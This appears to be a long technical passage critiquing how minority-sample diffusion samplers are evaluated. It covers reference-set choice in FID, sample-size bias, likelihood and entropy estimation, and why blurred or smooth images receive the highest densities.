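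In a maze, a program can use a simple rule to tell an unusual path from an impossible one. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) steered a path-planning diffusion model towards rarer solutions. The steered model found routes that ordinary sampling had missed, but it also tended to produce paths that were impossible to follow.

### Minority guidance and its unusual FID

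The steering method in the maze experiment came from *Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023), which removed the need for class labels. The paper measures an image's rarity with a minority score, computed by adding heavy noise to the image, having the diffusion model estimate the clean original in one step, and comparing the estimate with the original using LPIPS, a network-based measure of visual difference. The one-step estimate is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Common images dominate that average, so rare details such as hats and eyeglasses tend to disappear from it.

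Suppose a perched bird is at 0 and a bird in flight is at 1, and the noise hides almost everything about the pose, so the estimate is always close to the mean, 0.1. If we use squared error in place of LPIPS, the minority score is about 0.01 for a perched bird and 0.81 for a bird in flight. An image at 2, which shows nothing real, scores about 3.61. Like hardness, the minority score therefore ranks such an image above a rare real one.

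Um and colleagues sorted training images into up to 100 equal-sized levels of minority score. They trained a classifier to predict the level from a noisy image, then used it to steer the sampler towards the rarest levels. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, this lowered FID from 75.05 for ordinary sampling to 26.98. An adapted version of Sehwag and colleagues' method reached 27.97.

A good diffusion model scores an FID of 2.93 against the whole of CelebA, but 75 against only the 10,000 photographs with the greatest neighbour distance. Um and colleagues use the smaller set in their main comparison and explain that they want pictures close to real rare data. Scores from that comparison, such as 26.98, are therefore not comparable with ordinary FIDs.

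The toy generators' squared Fréchet distances to all the real birds and to the birds in flight alone, given below, show how much the choice matters.

| Generator | Output | Distance to all birds | Distance to birds in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% perched, 10% in flight | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 50% of each | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | perched only | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| D | in flight only | 0.90 | 0 |
| E | normal curve, mostly nonsense | 0 | 0.90 |

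The order almost reverses. D scores best against the birds in flight, although it has lost nine-tenths of the data, and A, the perfect copy, scores worse than B and no better than E. This ranking is sensible for someone who wants only flying birds, but it doesn't measure diversity, because a generator that repeated a single typical flying bird would also score well.

Um and colleagues did compare their method's images with all of CelebA, and it scored 2.91 against 2.93 for ordinary sampling. But for that run they targeted every level of rarity equally often and steered more gently. The result shows that the method can still reproduce the whole collection. It doesn't show how far the images depart from that collection when the method is steered towards rare ones.

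Precision can mislead when the reference set contains only rare images. Only a tenth of A's birds would fall within the support of the flying ones, but on CelebA, ordinary sampling had a precision of 0.97 against the rarest faces, higher than minority guidance, at 0.89. This is probably because the rarest photographs lie far apart, which makes the balls around them wide enough to include ordinary faces. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed's spheres similarly give high precision to a generator that stays inside the real data. A precision of 0.89 here is therefore poor evidence that the steered faces look real.

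### Who chooses the rare photographs

"The rarest photographs" depends on the score that ranks them. Um and colleagues repeated the CelebA comparison with reference sets chosen in four ways.

| Score used to choose the real faces | FID, ordinary sampling | FID, minority guidance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 75.05 | 26.98 | 64% |
| Local outlier factor | 32.50 | 25.41 | 22% |
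| Rarity Score | 60.68 | 20.68 | 66% |
| Minority score | 58.15 | 8.88 | 85% |

Minority guidance helps in every row, and it helps most when the minority score, which it optimises, is also used to pick the reference faces. On small ImageNet images, choosing the references differently changes which method ranks higher. The method of Sehwag and colleagues beat minority guidance when the references were chosen by neighbour distance (10.76 against 11.95, where lower is better) or by local outlier factor (8.28 against 8.96), but lost when they were chosen by minority score (12.57 against 5.88).

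Park and Um (2026) argue in *Beyond Generative Priors* that earlier methods look for what is rare in one model's training data, and that a wider notion of rarity is more useful. Their measure, JEPA-SCORE, comes from joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn by predicting the features of one part of an image from another. They count DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images, as a JEPA.

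JEPA-SCORE is the sum of the logarithms of the singular values of the network's Jacobian, which records how much each feature changes when each pixel changes. Earlier research found that this sum tends to be lower for rare images than for images in dense regions. On CIFAR-10, the 25 images with the lowest scores were mostly birds and aircraft, many of them ostriches and stealth planes. The sampler estimates the finished picture at intervals and pushes it towards a lower JEPA-SCORE. Calculating the full sum is too slow, so the sampler approximates it with roughly the ten largest singular values.

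Park and Um chose the photographs with the lowest JEPA-SCORE as their reference set. The table shows their CelebA results alongside those from *Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025), which used references chosen by neighbour distance.

| Sampler | FID, faces chosen by neighbour distance | FID, faces chosen by JEPA-SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.41 | 12.11 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 28.25 | 61.61 |
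| Minority guidance | 27.32 | 58.27 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 19.79 | 67.10 |
| JEPA guidance | not tested | 8.50 |

Among the first four methods, ordinary sampling is worst in one column and best in the other, and Boost-and-Skip is the reverse. Park and Um conclude that the earlier methods do not reach images that are rare in the real world. That may be right, but their own method also has an advantage because they picked the reference set using the same score that the method lowers. Ordinary sampling's low FID of 12.11 also suggests that the faces with the lowest JEPA-SCORE look fairly typical in Inception's features. The pattern is similar on ImageNet, where FID is 26.44 for ordinary sampling, 32.01 to 42.33 for the earlier methods and 18.33 for JEPA guidance.

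A fairer test would have people choose the rare photographs or, if that isn't possible, use a score that none of the methods optimises. It would also report FID against the whole collection.

### Too few rare photographs

A reference set of only rare images is small by definition, so FID's sample-size bias matters. Um and colleagues used the 5,000 rarest images for CIFAR-10, 50,000 for ImageNet and 1,000 for a collection of 13,640 brain scans, where the rare cases show severe brain shrinkage. By the rule that fits Chen's CIFAR-10 figures, a set of n photographs adds about 24,500/n to FID, so 5,000 references would add about 5 even for a perfect generator.

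For 1,000 reference images, the rule gives a sampling bias of about 25. That is probably too high, because the rule overestimates the bias below 2,000 images and brain scans vary less than photographs. Still, sampling bias could account for much of the brain-scan FIDs, which were 21.71 for ordinary sampling and 19.73 for minority guidance. A covariance estimated from only 1,000 scans also has no variance in more than half of Inception's 2,048 directions, so a generator's FID gets worse if its images vary in those directions, even if real rare scans do too.

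Every sampler in a table is compared with the same reference set, so the bias mostly hides how close they all are to perfect. It also makes a two-point gap hard to interpret without repeated runs or a baseline. Held-out real images chosen by the same rarity rule would provide a baseline, but the tables in *Don't Play Favorites* don't include it. Adding more photographs to the reference set would reduce the bias, but the added ones would be less unusual.

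The rarest images in a collection may also be its worst. Um and colleagues report that the minority score picks out some abnormal pictures in CelebA. If such pictures are in the reference set, a generator can lower its FID by producing similar ones.

### Cheaper steering, and how it can go wrong

Minority guidance needs a classifier, and training one for ImageNet takes many days of computing. Um and Ye (2024), in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*, introduced a sampler that doesn't need one. At some denoising steps, it estimates the finished picture, adds noise, estimates it again, and changes the half-finished picture so that the two estimates differ more. The self-guided sampler needs no preparation, whereas on CelebA the classifier for minority guidance took nearly 3 hours to prepare and those for the method of Sehwag and colleagues took 51.

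Boost-and-Skip is simpler still. It starts from noise with a variance of γ² instead of 1 and skips the earliest denoising steps. If the data are normally distributed with variance 1, the output has variance

1 + a²(γ² − 1)

where a is the fraction of the original image's signal that remains at the starting step. At the usual starting step a is almost zero, so stronger noise alone changes little. After skipping ahead to a step where a = 0.3, a noise variance of 4 raises the output's variance to 1.27. The sampler also has to add fresh noise at each step, because otherwise errors from the unusual start persist into the finished picture.

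Um, Kim and Ye compared the samplers on three datasets, with the rarest photographs by neighbour distance as references.

| Sampler | Bedrooms | ImageNet, 64 pixels | ImageNet, 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.30 | 18.37 | 13.22 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | not tested | 11.37 | 10.93 |
| Minority guidance | 41.75 | 12.47 | 11.44 |
| Self-guided | 36.94 | 11.24 | 9.98 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 44.77 | 12.68 | 10.04 |

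Boost-and-Skip takes 0.98 seconds to generate each small ImageNet image, while the self-guided sampler takes 2.80, so a slightly higher FID may be acceptable. On bedrooms, though, its precision was 0.78, compared with 0.87 for both guided samplers.

Both papers include experiments that show how steering damages images. In one Boost-and-Skip test, raising the variance of the starting noise from 1 to 4 improved the rare-only FID from 74.41 to 23.56 but lowered precision from 0.97 to 0.77. At a variance of 9, the damage was severe enough to show in either metric, with FID rising to 219.21 and precision falling to 0.05.

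Milder damage is harder to catch. Um and Ye compared a constant steering strength with one that fades as the picture takes shape. Constant steering had the better FID (34.01 against 37.78) but lower precision (0.56 against 0.87), meaning that more than four in ten of its pictures lay outside the estimated support of the real ones. The true share of bad pictures could be higher, since precision is lenient with a rare-only reference set. Um and Ye chose the fading version, but they would have chosen constant steering if they had gone by FID alone.

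### Steering text-to-image models

For text-to-image models there is no agreed collection of rare photographs for each prompt. Um and Ye tried their sampler on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and its pictures had higher neighbour distances and local outlier factors than ordinary ones. They showed sample images but reported no fidelity score, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether some of the extra rarity came from damage to the images.

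Park and Um reported CLIP score, PickScore, ImageReward and precision alongside JEPA-SCORE. They left out FID because it rewards copying COCO's photographs. MinorityPrompt is an earlier method designed for text-to-image models, and its figures here come from Park and Um's experiments.

| Model and sampler | JEPA-SCORE (lower is rarer) | CLIP score | PickScore | ImageReward | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
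| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary | −292 | 31.52 | 21.49 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, MinorityPrompt | −322 | 31.56 | 21.32 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, JEPA guidance | −355 | 31.46 | 21.50 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| SDXL-Lightning, ordinary | −283 | 31.57 | 22.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| SDXL-Lightning, MinorityPrompt | −302 | 31.36 | 22.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| SDXL-Lightning, JEPA guidance | −338 | 31.52 | 22.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

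JEPA guidance has the lowest JEPA-SCORE, which is expected because the method lowers that score. It is more useful to know that the preference scores hardly changed, while precision fell a little. On SDXL-Lightning, a prompt for three people in military attire produced older women in uniform, and a prompt for a baseball player produced a Black player. These images are valid and differ from the usual ones in ways the prompts left open.

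On Stable Diffusion 1.5, MinorityPrompt had the highest CLIP score and ImageReward but the lowest PickScore of the three samplers. Park and Um found that PickScore was better at detecting noise and artifacts, which the other two metrics often miss.

Their test of when to begin steering shows why JEPA-SCORE also needs to be used with another metric. Steering from the start, when the sampler's estimate of the finished picture was still blurry, gave an ImageReward of 0.11. Waiting until a fifth of the steps had passed gave 0.23. JEPA-SCORE was almost the same in both cases, at −356 and −361, so it did not detect that steering from the start made the pictures worse.

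Samplers can also be tested without rarity scores or reference sets, by checking whether their images help train a classifier. The developers of these samplers added generated faces to CelebA's training photographs and trained a classifier to recognize 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The score was 0.746 with real photographs alone and 0.742 with 50,000 ordinary generated faces added. It rose to 0.757 with 50,000 faces from the self-guided sampler, to 0.755 with Boost-and-Skip, and to 0.775 with 30,000 faces from JEPA guidance.

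Faces that were merely broken would be unlikely to help. But the gains are small, and overall accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point. The labels for the generated faces also came from another classifier, which may make more mistakes on unusual faces.

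## Blurred images with the highest likelihood, and the limits of entropy estimates

Sehwag and colleagues tested the diffusion model's probability estimate as a measure of rarity on 2,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They rejected it after finding that it correlated poorly with both neighbour distance and local outlier factor. That is a problem for De Santi and colleagues, who reward images for low probability density under the base model. If low density doesn't indicate a rare subject, entropy can rise without the model producing more kinds of image.

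### Following an image back to noise

Researchers often call an image's probability density under a model its likelihood. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, set out the usual way to calculate it. A diffusion model can generate images without any randomness after the starting noise, by following the probability-flow equation:

dx/dt = v(x, t) = f(t) x − ½ g(t)² s(x, t)

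Here x is the partly noisy image, t is the noise level, f and g are fixed by the noise schedule, and s is the network's estimate of the score, the direction towards more probable images. Solving the equation from high noise to low turns noise into an image. Solving it in reverse maps an image to a single noise pattern, whose density is easy to calculate because the noise is normally distributed.

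The density changes along the way. Where the flow doubles the spacing between neighbouring points in one direction, the density halves. The divergence of v measures the rate of this stretching. It adds up, over all D dimensions, how fast each component of the velocity grows in its own direction. Adding the accumulated stretching to the density of the noise gives

log p(x) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ div v(x_t, t) dt

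where x_T is the noise pattern and the integral runs from zero noise to full noise. Take generator E from the bird example, a normal curve with standard deviation 0.3. A flow that carries its images to noise with standard deviation 1 stretches them by a factor of 1/0.3, and the logarithm of that is 1.204. Every image therefore has a log density 1.204 higher than its noise pattern. The noise has an entropy of 1.419 nats, so E's entropy is 1.419 − 1.204 = 0.215, the figure in the table of toy generators.

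The divergence takes the most computation because it needs D separate derivatives, and Karczewski and colleagues estimate that each takes about two runs of the network. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture with 16,384 numbers, so a single exact step would take about 33,000 runs.

A random probe estimates the divergence with one derivative calculation, whatever the number of dimensions, but the estimate is noisy. The program draws a vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computes zᵀJz, where J is the table of derivatives. The average of zᵀJz over all such vectors is the sum of the diagonal of J, which is the divergence. For example, if J has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the divergence is 5. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 7 and 3, which average 5.

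Karczewski and colleagues also showed how to estimate the density without derivatives during ordinary sampling that adds fresh noise at each step. With an imperfect network, this estimate is too high on average and the standard bound for such samplers is too low, so the gap between them limits the error of both. In tests on two CIFAR-10 models, with 512 images from each, the correlations between the new estimate and the probability-flow value were 0.996 and 0.999.

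### From single images to an entropy

A Monte Carlo estimate of entropy is the average surprise (negative log-likelihood) of generated images under the generator's own network. De Santi and colleagues calculated one for their two-dimensional model, where the divergence has only two terms, but considered the calculation computationally prohibitive for Stable Diffusion.

With random probes it would probably have taken a lot of computing time but still been possible. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) needed at least 3 hours and 20 minutes on one graphics processor to score 50,000 images of 64×64 pixels, with 100 noise levels and 10 random samples at each. Stable Diffusion's network is far larger and guidance doubles the number of runs, but De Santi and colleagues evaluated only 3,000 images per model. The errors in the answer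 are a more serious obstacle than the computing time.

Some of the error comes from the network's imperfect score. The equation gives the exact density for images that the flow itself would produce, apart from errors due to the finite number of steps. A sampler that adds fresh noise, like the one De Santi and colleagues used for their density plots, produces a slightly different distribution of images. If they averaged log p over such samples, the result was strictly a cross-entropy between the two distributions, which can't be lower than the entropy of the samples.

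The probability of a rare kind of image is also hard to estimate from the score. Comparing it with the probability of a separate kind requires adding up the score along a path between them, where there are few or no images to train on. Guth and colleagues demonstrated this with a mixture of two 1,000-dimensional normal distributions with the same centre but different widths. A network that learned the score of the clean data was accurate where the samples lay but got the relative heights of the two parts wrong. Diffusion models largely avoid this problem because enough noise makes separate kinds merge, and the scores at the noise levels where they merge determine how much probability each receives. An error at those levels would change the estimated share of the rare kind.

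Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) point out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a continuous model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high density, even on test images, by concentrating its probability on those numbers. The usual remedy is to add a little uniform noise to every pixel. Guth and colleagues found that such choices, along with how researchers shrink the images and which type of estimate they use, can shift published scores by 0.5 bits per dimension or more. Bits per dimension are an image's surprise, in base-2 logarithms, divided by the number of values in the image.

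Even when log p is calculated exactly, an entropy estimate has sampling error because it is an average over sampled images. Karczewski and colleagues scored 1,024 images from a CIFAR-10 model and found a mean of 4.55 bits per dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.46 between images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the standard deviation per image is about 1,400 bits. A generator that learned to make twice as many kinds of image, all equally common, would gain one bit of entropy. Reducing the standard error of the average to one bit would take about two million images.

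### The most probable images are blurs and cartoons

Karczewski and colleagues studied which images a diffusion model assigns the highest likelihood. Their sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level, then removes the remaining noise without adding any. It follows an equation that would lead to the most probable result if the data were normally distributed. The equation is only an approximation for other data, but it worked well on CIFAR-10. They compared the sampler's images with 512 ordinary completions at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary completion had a higher likelihood.

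The sampler produced blank images when it switched at high noise, cartoon-like drawings at moderate noise and blurred pictures at low noise, although the training data contained no cartoons. The table compares the average surprise, in bits per dimension, of ordinary images with the lowest average the new sampler reached. Lower values mean more probable images.

| Model | Ordinary images | High-density images |
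|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.55 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256×256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256×256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 |

For the faces, a gap of 5 bits in each of 196,608 dimensions makes the density of the unnatural pictures about 10 to the power 297,000 times higher. Ordinary sampling still never returns them, because how often a kind of image appears depends on its density multiplied by the volume it occupies, and smooth images occupy very little volume. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any one sequence with 600 heads. Nobody ever sees it, because there are so many more sequences with about 600 heads.

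Karczewski and colleagues measured the likelihood of test photographs of faces at seven blur strengths, including zero, with 192 images at each. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the image became after PNG compression, a lossless method that needs less space for simpler pictures. The heavily blurred images probably account for part of that figure, because they widen the range of both quantities. The correlation among unblurred photographs alone could be much weaker.

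Guth and colleagues found a similar pattern without adding any blur. They estimated the probability density of 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, reduced to 64×64 pixels and greyscale. The most probable ones showed small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, and the least probable were full of dense texture. Brightness had little effect on the probability, while higher contrast lowered it. The highest density was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest.

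The likely explanation is the number of directions in which an image can vary and still look like the data. In a patch of leaves, almost every pixel can change a little, so the probability spreads over nearly all 4,096 dimensions. In a blank wall, most changes would look wrong, so the probability concentrates in a few directions. Each direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1 adds 4.6 nats to the log density. Guth and colleagues measured the number of directions and found it close to the maximum around low-probability photographs and much smaller around high-probability ones.

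### Rare subjects can have high density

Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the poor correlation in their test might come from the diffusion model's approximate likelihoods, so they scored several sets of images with DenseFlow, a different type of generator that computes exact likelihoods. Lower scores again mean more probable images.

| Images | Average surprise under DenseFlow |
|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 3.4 |
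| Ordinary diffusion samples | 3.3 |
| BigGAN samples | 3.1 |
| Photographs close to, but outside, the training distribution | 2.9 |
| Diffusion samples steered towards rare regions | 2.8 |
| Renditions, such as artworks | 2.5 |
| Sketches | 1.2 |

Sketches are rare in the training data, yet they have by far the highest likelihood. A sketch is mostly blank paper, so this fits the pattern seen with blurred images and cartoons. The steered samples also look more probable than ordinary ones, although they are rarer when measured by a classifier's features. Steering sometimes changed the background, and a plainer background would raise a picture's likelihood under DenseFlow.

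A rare kind of picture can have a higher density than a common one. In the bird example, suppose perched birds sit among leaves and flying birds cross an empty sky, with flying birds still making up only 10% of the pictures. Each picture also has 1,000 detail values, which vary with a standard deviation of 1 among the leaves and 0.5 in the sky. A typical picture of a flying bird then has a log density 691 nats higher than a typical picture of a perched bird. The plain sky adds 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats, and the rarity of flying birds subtracts ln 9, or 2.2 nats.

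In this example, maximising surprise would remove the rare birds. At α = 2, the ideal solution to De Santi and colleagues' fine-tuning objective is the square root of the base density, rescaled. When the pictures had no detail, this raised the share of flying birds from 10% to 25%. With the detail values, the share falls to about 10⁻¹⁵¹. Even at α = 10, which keeps the model much closer to its starting point, the share falls to about 10⁻³¹, and almost all the output is birds among leaves.

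Three short rounds of training on a real model come nowhere near this ideal solution, and real kinds of building probably differ less in detail. But a model pushed towards low density should still produce more complex pictures even if it finds no new kind of building, so the greater complexity of the later architecture pictures is weak evidence of exploration. The effect also occurs in Stable Diffusion's latents, as Karczewski and colleagues got cartoon-like and blurred pictures from version 2.1 too. A low probability density in pixels or latents is therefore often a sign of fine detail, and only weak evidence of an unusual subject.

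### Entropy in 16,384 dimensions

The same imbalance affects entropy. When a generator makes several kinds of image that don't overlap, its entropy is the entropy of their shares plus the average entropy within each kind. Doubling the number of equally common kinds adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in any number of dimensions. Stretching every kind by 1% in every dimension adds ln 1.01, or about 0.01 nats, per dimension.

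| Space | Dimensions | Entropy added by a 1% stretch, nats | Entropy added by doubling the kinds, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy model | 2 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| DINOv2 features | 768 | 7.6 | 0.69 |
| Inception features | 2,048 | 20.4 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion latent | 16,384 | 163 | 0.69 |
| Colour image, 256×256 pixels | 196,608 | 1,956 | 0.69 |

In two dimensions, new kinds of sample contribute most of the entropy, so entropy was a sensible measure for De Santi and colleagues' small experiment. In Stable Diffusion's latent space, stretching the distribution by 0.004% in every dimension adds as much entropy as doubling the number of kinds of picture. A model that lost nine of ten equally common kinds would lose 2.3 nats, but stretching the remaining kind by 0.1% would add 16.4 nats. A viewer would notice the missing kinds but probably not the stretch.

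If De Santi and colleagues had computed the entropy of their fine-tuned models, a rise of some hundreds of nats could therefore have come from slightly stronger textures. Entropy is the quantity their theory maximises, but measuring it would not have shown whether the buildings were more varied.

### The two directions of cross-entropy

Most published likelihoods measure H(p, q), the average surprisal of real images under the generator, whereas the reward for exploration is based on H(q, p). The toy generators score very differently on the two.

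| Generator | H(q, p): generated images, data's probabilities | H(p, q): real images, generator's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A, a perfect copy | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| B, half of each pose | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| C, perched only | 0.105 | infinite |
| D, in flight only | 2.303 | infinite |
| E, normal curve | infinite | 0.215, on the continuous scale |

H(p, q) penalizes a generator without limit for leaving out a kind of image, so it separates C and D from the rest. But it penalizes nonsense only lightly. E almost never produces a valid bird, yet its score is finite because H(p, q) depends only on the density E gives to real images.

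Theis and colleagues showed that a model can have a high log-likelihood even when almost all its images are noise. If 99% of a good model's samples are replaced with white noise, the density at any real image is still at least a hundredth of what it was, so the log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Differences between CIFAR-10 models can be thousands of nats. A drop of 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per dimension over 3,072 dimensions, and papers usually report only two decimals.

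Replacing the noise with copies of training images makes 99% of the output look perfect, and the log-likelihood again falls by no more than 4.61 nats. A model that only stores training images and adds imperceptible noise gives convincing samples but a very poor likelihood on new photographs. Theis and colleagues concluded that likelihood and the look of the samples are largely independent for high-dimensional data.

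A kind of image that the generator almost never produces is just as hard to detect with this score. If a generator showed birds in flight 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, H(p, q) would rise from 0.325 to 0.692 nats. In a CIFAR-10 model, an increase of that size would be about 0.0002 bits per dimension. The penalty is infinite only when the model gives that kind of image zero probability, which doesn't happen in a diffusion model that gives some density to every grid of pixels.

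H(q, p) rises sharply for noise images, because they have a very low density under a model of photographs. But successful exploration would also raise it, and blurred output lowers it.

### Networks that output a probability directly

Newer methods make densities much faster to compute and easier to compare. Guth and colleagues trained a network to output the surprise of an image at any noise level, a method they call dual score matching. The training has two targets. The change in the output when the image changes must match the noise that the program added, as in ordinary diffusion training. The change in the output when the noise variance t changes must match

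d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²)

on average, where x is the clean image, y the noisy one and d the number of dimensions. This second target ties the noise levels together, so that probabilities of separate kinds become comparable. At the highest noise level the images have almost exactly a known normal distribution, and that fixes the remaining constant.

In the example with two normal distributions of different widths, the method recovered the correct heights where ordinary score matching had failed. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, it reached 3.36 bits per dimension, within the range of 2.99 to 3.81 for seven other models. After training, it scored 50,000 images in 12 seconds, about a thousand times faster than the method based on an ordinary diffusion network, but it took 120 hours to train, compared with 32 for that method.

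Guth and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities depend on the particular training photographs. They trained two networks on separate sets and compared the probabilities each network computed for the same images. With 100 images in each set, the two networks' probabilities differed widely. With 100,000, they were nearly equal for every image, although the most probable images needed the most training data to match. This agreement shows that the estimates are stable, but both networks could share a bias, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge. They have no theoretical guarantee that their training leads to the true density.

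One could estimate a generator's entropy by training such a network on its output and averaging the surprise. That looks feasible for small images, but a systematic error of only 0.01 bits per dimension would come to 123 bits for a 64×64 colour image, while doubling the number of kinds of image the generator produces would add only one bit to the entropy.

Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extended the method to noise that differs between parts of an image or between coarse and fine detail. A missing square in a photograph is equivalent to very strong noise in that square, so one network can give the probability of each possible way to fill the gap. Some evidence suggests that these probabilities are meaningful. When the size of the square and the strength of its noise were unknown, the most probable size and strength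 under the network were close to the true ones. A network trained without the target that links the noise types failed this test.

Zilberstein and colleagues compared three methods for filling a gap in a face. Their results show that comparing the density of generated images with that of real ones is more useful than treating a higher or lower value as good. RED-Diff's fillings were smoother and more probable than the real photograph, DPS's were less probable, and those from their own sampler had about the same probability. Generated images that are much more probable than real ones are likely too smooth, and those that are much less probable may contain artifacts or noise. However, the same network was used both to generate samples and to estimate their probability, which favours their own method. A match in probability also doesn't measure variety. They mention entropy estimates only as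 a possible later use.

### Densities in feature space

Density estimates can also use features from a pre-trained network, which respond less to texture than raw pixels do. The Gaussian cross-entropy in Inception features and truncated CLIP entropy both do this and assume a normal distribution. A Parzen window estimate is more flexible. It places a small normal curve on each generated image and adds the curves to form a density, which one can then evaluate at real images. Theis and colleagues tested this method on pixels and advised against it. Even for patches of 6×6 pixels and a very large number of samples, the estimate was far from the true log-likelihood. A higher score should mean closer to the real data, but on images of handwritten digits, real samples scored 243 nats while a simple model based on k-means scored 313. K-means produces averages of similar images, which probably helped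 because an average tends to lie closer to a new digit than another real digit does.

Feature Likelihood Divergence applies a related idea to features. It also puts a normal curve on each generated image, but fits each curve's width separately to the training photographs, then measures how probable held-out photographs are. If the generator has copied a training photograph, the curve fitted to that copy becomes very narrow and adds almost nothing to the density at new photographs, so the measure can detect copying that would improve FID. If a kind of image is missing from the generator's output, the density at held-out photographs of that kind also falls. But this is cross-entropy in the direction H(p, q), so the argument about noise still applies. If 99% of the generated images were nonsense, the score would worsen by ln 100, plus the effect of having only a hundredth as many good images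 to cover the real photographs.

Nearest-neighbour estimators measure entropy itself and need no network that outputs probabilities. The standard version by Kozachenko and Leonenko takes the distance ε from each of n images to its nearest neighbour and calculates

H ≈ ln n + 0.577 + ln V + d × (average of ln ε)

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The idea is that images lie far apart when the distribution is spread out. The estimate falls to minus infinity if even two of the images are identical, because the logarithm of a zero distance is minus infinity.

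The formula assumes that the density is roughly constant inside each ball that reaches to the nearest neighbour. This is reasonable in one or two dimensions with many samples, but not in 2,048 dimensions. For 3,000 samples from a standard normal distribution in 2,048 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is about 61 away, while the samples lie only about 45 from the centre. Each ball therefore reaches past the centre of the distribution, as the balls used to compute precision and recall do on a high-dimensional sphere. The true entropy is 2,906 nats, and the estimate is about 600 nats too high. A million samples would reduce the error only to about 580 nats.

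Two generators scored with the same number of images would share much of this bias, so the difference between their estimates is more useful than either value. But the difference still depends on the scale of the features. If one generator's features spread 1% wider than the other's, its estimate is 20 nats higher, about 30 times the true gain from doubling the number of kinds.
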